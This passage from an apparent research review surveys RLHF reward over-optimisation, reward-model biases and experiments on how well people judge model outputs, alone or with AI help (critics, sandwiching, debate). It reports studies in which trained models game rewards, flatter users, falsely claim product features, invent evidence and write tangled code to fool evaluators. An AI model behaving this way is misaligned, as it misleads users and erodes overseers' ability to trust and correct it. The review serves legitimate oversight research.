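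This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of old comparisons. It covers only helpfulness, though, and doesn't separate the effect of one round from that of several. The reward model was also less accurate on better answers. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time on early models' answers, 70% on the selected ones and 67% on answers from the newest policies.

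Bai and colleagues collected harmlessness data by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two replies. The data therefore showed what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request looks like. More of the same feedback would not have solved this problem. The policy learned to refuse because refusals received very high scores, which made it hard to provoke but not very helpful. To compensate, the researchers trained on more requests for help, and they planned to ask raters to choose the best reply in future.

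### The over-optimisation curve

To plot the decline in detail, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, plays the part of the people. Its score counts as the truth, so the researchers call it the "gold" score.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers.
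3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from up to 90,000 of these labels.
4. A policy trains against one of the smaller models, or that model picks the best of N answers, while the researchers track both scores.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score follows

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

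Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how fast the smaller model's errors reduce that gain as d grows. (This β is different from the one that sets the strength of optimisation.) The score peaks when d is α/(2β). With α at 0.8, the table compares β values of 0.16 and 0.08.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold gain if β = 0.16 | Gold gain if β = 0.08 |
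|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.93 | 1.73 |

With the larger β, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,000. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces the second d with its logarithm, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve to results already seen.

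Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The penalty for drift worked like stopping training early. At a given distance, it gave no better gold score than training without it, though the researchers warn that other settings might change this.

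Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and it didn't exploit the reward model's errors any more than the smaller one did. This counts against the idea that reward hacking must get worse as models grow. But they tested only two sizes, and neither policy could have worked out how to manipulate the reward model. They say that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

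The biggest limitation is that the gold judge's labels are always consistent and are correct by definition. The experiment measures how far a reward model strays from those labels, but not how well the labels reflect what people want.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but these methods also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well too. The judge was again a model, GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

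### How far more comparisons go

Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the most that training can add to the true reward is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.3σ, and allowing a divergence above 5.3 does not raise this limit. Ten million comparisons, a thousand times as many, raise the limit by about half, to 4.9σ.

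To test this, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with each smaller model. For the smallest one, a curve based on the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, a curve based on log M for 99.0%, and a straight line for only 57%. Returns clearly diminish, but these results barely distinguish between the first two curves. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

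However, the theory assumes that the developer picks every pair of answers before knowing anything about their quality. Iteration breaks this assumption by design, because earlier feedback has already steered the policy towards better answers. The limit therefore applies to a fixed dataset, and Aouad and colleagues leave data collected in response to earlier results for future work.

### Repeating the cycle

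Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd ln k. Four rounds add 1.39βd to the result of one round, and sixteen add twice that. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. Their gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy had 410 million parameters. Each round used new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. With one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, the score stayed positive at the same distance. The gains faded after the third round for most versions of the method, and some over-optimisation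 remained in all of them.

When the researchers repeated the cycle, they got the best results by keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the original model each time. When each round instead continued from the last policy, a policy that had over-optimised in the second round didn't recover in later ones. Keeping every comparison gave them four times as much data by the end, which could have improved the results by itself, but fresh data helped too, since a version that used only the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse.

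These results agree with those of Bai and colleagues and with the wider literature, where Dong and colleagues report that training with repeated feedback usually beats training on a fixed dataset by a large margin. But Bai and colleagues, who used human raters, did not vary the number of rounds, and Wolf and colleagues, who tracked the rounds, used small models and no people. Wolf and colleagues' gold judge was also as reliable in the fourth round as in the first, whereas human raters may become less reliable as the answers get harder to tell apart.

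### Biases in current reward models

Developers have known about some of these errors for years and have tried to remove them through training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking, without gathering new feedback or training a policy.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can create the opposite bias. An older model favoured long answers, as many early ones did. The developers of newer models chose their training data to prevent this, and several of those models now sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five models were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

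The researchers tested for sycophancy by adding a user's suggestion to questions that each reward model answered correctly without one. An ideal model would agree with all the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
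| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to each bias and removing it. This lowered accuracy on a standard test by less than one percentage point. The same method failed for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. They did not trace where the biases came from, so we can't tell how much human raters contributed to them.

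### Satisfied users, worse decisions

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to study what happens when the judge is satisfied but mistaken, which an experiment with a gold judge can't show. A chatbot sees a table of each product's features, while the customer sees at most the price and has to ask about the rest. The customer then chooses one of three products, or none, and rates the service before finding out whether the product is suitable. The outcome is scored as −1 if the product lacks the feature the customer needs, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if the product is suitable. Llama-3.1-70B played every customer during training, so the feedback came from an AI, although the researchers call the method RLHF.

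As training went on, customer satisfaction rose but the average value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. When a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, the trained chatbot said that two of the products had it, though none did.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often chatbots trained in this way claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the results for one of them, Llama-3-8B:

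| What the chatbot's table said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 88% | 98% |
| Nothing either way | 21% | 85% |
| The product lacks it | 12% | 68% |

After training, more than 80% of the model's answers got the top satisfaction rating. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions to estimate which claims it treated as true. They concluded that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the facts, rather than become confused about them. This resembles what Cotra feared, though the model was far too weak to be dangerous.

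The shop setting rewards deception unusually strongly because the customer can't check any claim before giving the rating. An annotator who could read the table would have rated the false claims lower. The effect was also much smaller in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, where four forms of misleading language, such as vague qualifiers and true statements chosen to mislead, each became 8 to 10 percentage points more common. An AI judge counted these cases. Its verdicts matched those of most human participants 70% to 90% of the time, but the participants hardly agreed with one another about what was misleading.

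Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) as a remedy. Before giving a rating, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. With this change, both satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose during training. In a separate study, human participants also made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbots trained this way. The simulation need not be perfectly accurate. It runs without access to the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too hopeful.

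Simulating the outcome in the shop only requires reading the feature table, but an evaluator could not check the simulator's forecast for a thirty-year pension plan before rating the plan.

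## Experiments on how well unaided people judge model outputs

Most researchers who plotted over-optimisation used a model as the judge and treated its labels as correct. Human raters disagree with one another, and sometimes they all make the same mistake. Collecting more judgements averages out random errors but not shared ones.

### How often raters agree

OpenAI hired a second group of contractors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, to evaluate InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that these contractors agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% among the contractors who supplied the training data. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers also agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between the outputs in each pair would agree half the time.

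An agreement rate of 73% can have different causes. If every pair is equally hard, each rater chooses the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A majority vote among five raters would then pick that answer 97% of the time. But the rate would also be 73% if raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and guessed on the rest, and extra votes would add nothing on the pairs where they guessed.

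The contractors' choices reflected more than personal taste. OpenAI divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the remaining group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

None of these figures measures accuracy, since raters can agree and all be wrong.

### Swapped choices

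Raters may also be unsure of their own preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when a website misreports what they chose. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces. When the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, people noticed at the time in only 13% of cases.

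Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public data. After half of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, with a heading that said they had picked it.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One of them had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in a worse answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

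People probably noticed more swaps than they reported. Two AI models sorted the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. About 40% of participants showed awareness of the swaps at some point. Nine described the trick in the final questionnaire even though they had not objected to any swap. They may have thought the swaps were a website error.

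Wu's experiment is good evidence that people's explanations are a poor guide to why they chose an answer, which matters to developers who ask raters for reasons as well as choices. It is much weaker evidence that the choices themselves are arbitrary. The 91% figure is not the share of labels that are wrong, because a real annotation platform records the original click. The participants also judged each pair only once, and researchers would need to show people the same pairs again on another day to find out how stable their preferences are.

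Wu's participants also matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56% of the time, a more worrying result for RLHF. Anthropic's own researchers had matched its raters about 63% of the time.

Wu also trained reward models on the same data after reversing some of the labels. With 10% of labels reversed at random, accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watched only that figure would probably not notice. With 30% reversed at random, the smaller of Wu's two reward models ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. When Wu instead reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, this rose to 40%. Mistakes on close calls therefore change a model's rankings more than the same number of random mistakes. But Wu reversed all of these close calls, whereas raters who guess would get about half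 of them right.

### Errors that look correct

The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an early example of an error that raters shared. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The raters needed better information, which was easy to supply in this case.

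It is harder to supply when a language model argues for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such errors more convincing. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive or by designing rewards that were easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training has the same effect when nobody intends it. They used two tasks for which they had reliable answers:

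- **Reading.** The model reads a passage, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- **Programming.** The model writes a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of the Python language had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run it on tests that they wrote themselves.

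For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots.

For programming, the researchers did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward is a stand-in for human feedback, but it predicted an evaluator's verdicts almost as well as another evaluator's verdicts did.

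Evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether a model had been through RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

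The paper's best-known figures, increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the false-positive rate, are differences in percentage points and come from the first and last rows. Out of every 100 wrong answers in the first row, evaluators accepted 41 before the model's training and 65 afterwards, a relative increase of 59%. Their verdicts on that model's answers became less accurate than chance. Across the three settings, evaluators' approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models hardly became more accurate.

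Evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading models from both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written by the model after its training. The extra mistakes therefore did not come from reduced effort. They were also not limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the outputs produced after training.

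Before training, the reading model sometimes defended both answers in the same argument, which revealed its mistakes. Afterwards it argued consistently for one answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model learned to write tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed all the evaluators' tests but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58% of the dataset's tests, but its clear structure helped evaluators find the mistake.

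The researchers also trained models by rewarding them only for being correct. Accuracy then improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to mislead people because the rewards were flawed, and that reinforcement learning alone would not have had this effect.

Most people need about 15 minutes to read 4,000 words, so the reading results, which come from people given three minutes, apply to hurried judges. Many real judges are also hurried, including users who click on whichever of two chatbot answers they prefer.

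### Repairing the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they reran the reading experiment, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They found a likely cause in the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check which questions a reader could still answer from the shortened text, and it classified about 86% to 88% as unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it, but the policy could still learn to sound convincing.

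Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and made the policy explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. A training curve in their appendix shows 36% and 70% instead.

When they removed the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as it had when they reran the original code, so the new model or the new prompt must also have made a difference. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, so they conclude that it had disappeared even in this version. Wen and colleagues had instead measured whether people approved of more answers although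 the model was not right more often, which could still happen with accuracy close to chance.

The re-examination has a larger gap, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They showed that the repaired model makes fewer mistakes, but not that people catch its remaining mistakes more easily. Training could both reduce the number of mistakes and make the remaining ones harder to catch. In the original study with this reward model, evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards. If those rates held while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, evaluators would accept 24 wrong answers in every 100 answers before training and 20 afterwards. They would be slightly safer overall, although they would be more likely to accept any given mistake.

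They also reran only one of the three settings, since each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point increase, but it too had never received the stories. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not test this and would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect on programming.

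The original researchers defend their design, saying that popular training software often shortens inputs and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have the same problem. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that others could draw the line between intended and unintended differently.

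An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite right to object that the paper mentions neither choice. However, the table does not show that the policy's stories were cut short.

The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the policy. Real judges often cannot check everything, although the evaluators in this study had the passage and could search it for a quotation. But a developer who found that the policy was answering questions about stories it had mostly not received would fix that.

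Nobody disputes that the people in the study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but there is disagreement about whether standard RLHF would have the same effect. The reading experiment mainly shows what happens when a policy can learn to be convincing but not to be right. Bugs can cause this, and so can tasks such as forecasting the effects of a pension plan, where neither the policy nor the judge can find out the answer in time. The study therefore gives reason to worry about such tasks, but its figures are not a good estimate of how much standard RLHF misleads people.

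Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is with annotator feedback.

### Persuading people

Recent models are also very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the statement by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again.

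The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

These experiments measured persuasion, which is different from fooling a rater. Most of the participants gave opinions on policy, for which there was no answer key, and an honest argument for a sound policy would count as a success. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade. They did not ask participants to check the persuader's claims, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators extra for correct verdicts. The experiments therefore do not show whether RLHF teaches models to persuade without being told to,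 or how often a careful rater would accept a false answer.

In a result relevant to raters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of claims in a conversation that an automated check judged inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against AI.

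If raters respond the same way, they will tend to reward answers with many claims, whether or not the claims are true. In the three experiments on opinions, the AI systems' persuasive effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. But this fading would not undo the damage in RLHF, because the reward model learns from what raters chose at the time.

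## Experiments in which AI helps people judge

Raters who accept a convincing mistake might reject it if an AI assistant pointed it out. But the assistant can be wrong too, and raters who need its help may be unable to tell. To test whether such help works, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the raters but that someone else can grade.

### Sandwiching

Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed a test called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

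1. Researchers choose a task that a model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts.
2. Ordinary people try to get the model to do the task well. They may question it, train it or use other AI tools, but they may not consult experts or anything that experts have written.
3. When they are satisfied, experts mark the results.
4. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and start again.

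Medical advice is the standard example. GPT-3 was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on outdated studies and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training have to get sound advice from it, perhaps by asking the same question in many ways and keeping only the consistent answers. Doctors then grade the advice. Training the model on doctors' answers would be easier, but researchers would learn nothing from it about tasks that no expert can do.

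Cotra expects that a method that works on several tasks, for people of differing ability, will probably keep working when a model becomes slightly better than the best experts. Sandwiching can't test this last step, because nobody could grade the results. She acknowledges that the test isn't designed to catch a model that behaves well only until it can safely stop, though she hopes that milder forms of this behaviour would appear first.

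A commenter on her essay doubts that non-experts can close the gap. The commenter gives the example of a contract drafted by a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business. People have had centuries to improve this arrangement, yet the commenter would still expect an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

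In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to mark the answers. Some were exam questions that often require specialised knowledge. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. For the story questions, the assistant had the full text.

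| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. A fifth person on each task scored far higher than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). The researchers excluded these two people because sandwiching requires people who can't do the task well. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

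Participants found ways to check the assistant. They asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early on. They asked about each option separately, each in a fresh conversation, to expose contradictions. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. The assistant tended to accept participants' corrections, even mistaken ones.

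The AI's help raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Some participants didn't know enough to question false claims that sounded plausible, so they accepted them. A developer who used these answers as training data would train the model on about 16 wrong answers among the 84 most confident ones.

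### Critics for summaries

An assistant can also have the narrower job of pointing out flaws, leaving the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. Raters listed every flaw they could find, either alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms. With the criticisms, they found about 50% more flaws, and they found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% alone.

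A longer list of flaws could just mean that raters had accepted bad criticisms. To check this, the researchers asked some people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to notice. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The people who had written these summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones. The extra criticisms were therefore about as good as the others, which is the study's strongest evidence that the help was real. Even with help, though, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional criticisms concerned minor flaws.

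A model is less useful as a critic if it can detect a flaw but doesn't describe it. Saunders and colleagues looked for this gap by having a model write two summaries, then comparing two ways of choosing the better one. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, the model criticised both summaries, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. The first method led to better choices, which suggests that the estimates reflected something missing from the written criticisms. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. But the gap didn't shrink as models got larger.

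The researchers suggest that the model might recognise the style of a careless writer and mark the summary down without finding any particular mistake, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model concealed flaws. In the artificial tasks, the gap appeared on a logic puzzle, but the criticisms were the better guide on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions.

### Critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programs written by ChatGPT. Raters often can't tell whether a criticism of a program is right, so the researchers created bugs whose location they knew:

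1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program and describes it.
2. Models write several criticisms of the program.
3. The contractor, who knows where the bug is, rates the criticisms.
4. The critic trains on these ratings with RLHF.

The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the added bugs than contractors did. They typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they tended to write short reviews, and some didn't know the software libraries involved. The researchers believe better reviewers could beat the critic, but these contractors came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's criticisms to people's 63% of the time.

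The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list is more likely to include any given bug. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly they favoured long criticisms, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

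When contractors started from the critic's review, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The combined reviews were about as complete as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people alone. The contractors thus helped mainly by rejecting false reports and did little to catch bugs the critic had missed. This fits Leike's argument that people can confirm a reported bug more easily than they can find one.

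The critic was also useful beyond code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person read its criticism and agreed 24% of the time that the problem was substantial. Second raters who saw no criticism marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and its criticism may have persuaded some raters. Still, the critic probably revealed many faults that the original raters had missed.

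McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of reviews, but not of a model trained on them. They note that a critic could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which might make RLHF worse. The programs in their study were also short, whereas a serious bug in a large system may involve many files.

### Summarising a book in parts

The main practical test of dividing a task into smaller ones is a project on summarising books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 as follows:

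1. A fixed algorithm cuts a book into short sections, and the model summarises each one.
2. The model summarises groups of these summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time at the first level.
3. It repeats this until a single summary covers the whole book.
4. People write example summaries and compare the model's attempts at each level, and the model trains on both.

People judged each summary only against the text it condensed, which was either a section of the book or a set of shorter summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book. Judging summaries against the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. The method worked on books with hundreds of thousands of words, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at once. A person could also trace a doubtful claim in the final summary back to the page it came from.

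However, only about 5% of the books got a summary as good as one written by a person. The other summaries often left out important details or didn't reflect the wider context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best summary from the RLHF model begins with his election as president and omits his youth and marriage, which the best human summary covers. A summary from a version of the model trained only on examples mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

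The design makes losses like these likely. When the model summarises an early section, it has summaries of earlier parts but nothing from later ones, so it can't tell which small details will matter at the end. If it leaves one out, no later step can restore it. Training also rewarded each summary separately, so the model got no extra reward when a section's summary improved the final one.

The project shows that people can train a model on work too long for them to read. It's weaker evidence for amplification or recursive reward modelling in general, because an algorithm divided the work and every smaller task was another summary. Few hard problems can be divided so neatly. Most adults could also read a novel if they had enough time, whereas some tasks would remain too difficult for them however long they had.

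### Trusting the assistant too much

Help from an AI can make people worse judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who see a persuasive explanation alongside an answer might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which kinds of help have this effect. They asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person and 80.6% for a majority vote.

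The researchers sampled the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. When people decided these sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain was only about 1.6 points because the sentences people decided, on which they were 11 points more accurate than the AI, made up just 15% of the total.

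Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output on the doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No clear change | No clear change |

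The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed their accuracy most when it was wrong, so they didn't reliably improve accuracy overall. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this, and neither did repeated warnings that the AI could be mistaken. Only quoted evidence reliably improved accuracy, probably because raters had to draw their own conclusions from it.

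In another experiment, raters with quoted evidence decided the doubtful sentences by majority vote, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. After more practice, people working alone were right about 82.7% of all the sentences. By then, evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

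The study is strong evidence that the form of help matters, and that a developer can't test the help once and assume it will keep working. It can't show whether people could correct an AI that is better than every human checker, because the researchers treated the answers of careful human raters as correct.

### Debates before human judges

Two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues found that debate didn't help people answer questions about stories they hadn't read in full. Debate is supposed to protect judges from one-sided persuasion, since an opponent can attack bad arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people who knew a story argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, and judges chose between them. The judges did no better with the arguments than without them, and a sequel found that adding a round of counter-arguments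 didn't help either. Judges did do better when they were given passages that people had selected from the story.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates between people. The debaters had the story, while the judges saw only the quotations the debaters chose. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argued unopposed for an answer that was wrong half the time.

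Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This gives hope that debate will scale, because greater persuasiveness would probably do harm if it helped liars as much as honest debaters.

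Much of the rise from 60% to 88% may come from the text debaters quoted. A judge who hasn't read a story learns a lot from a few well-chosen quotations, whether or not anyone argues about them. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people with little time to read raised their accuracy by 28 points just by chatting with an assistant that had the story. Comparing debate with consultancy better measures what an opponent adds, because a consultant can quote the story too.

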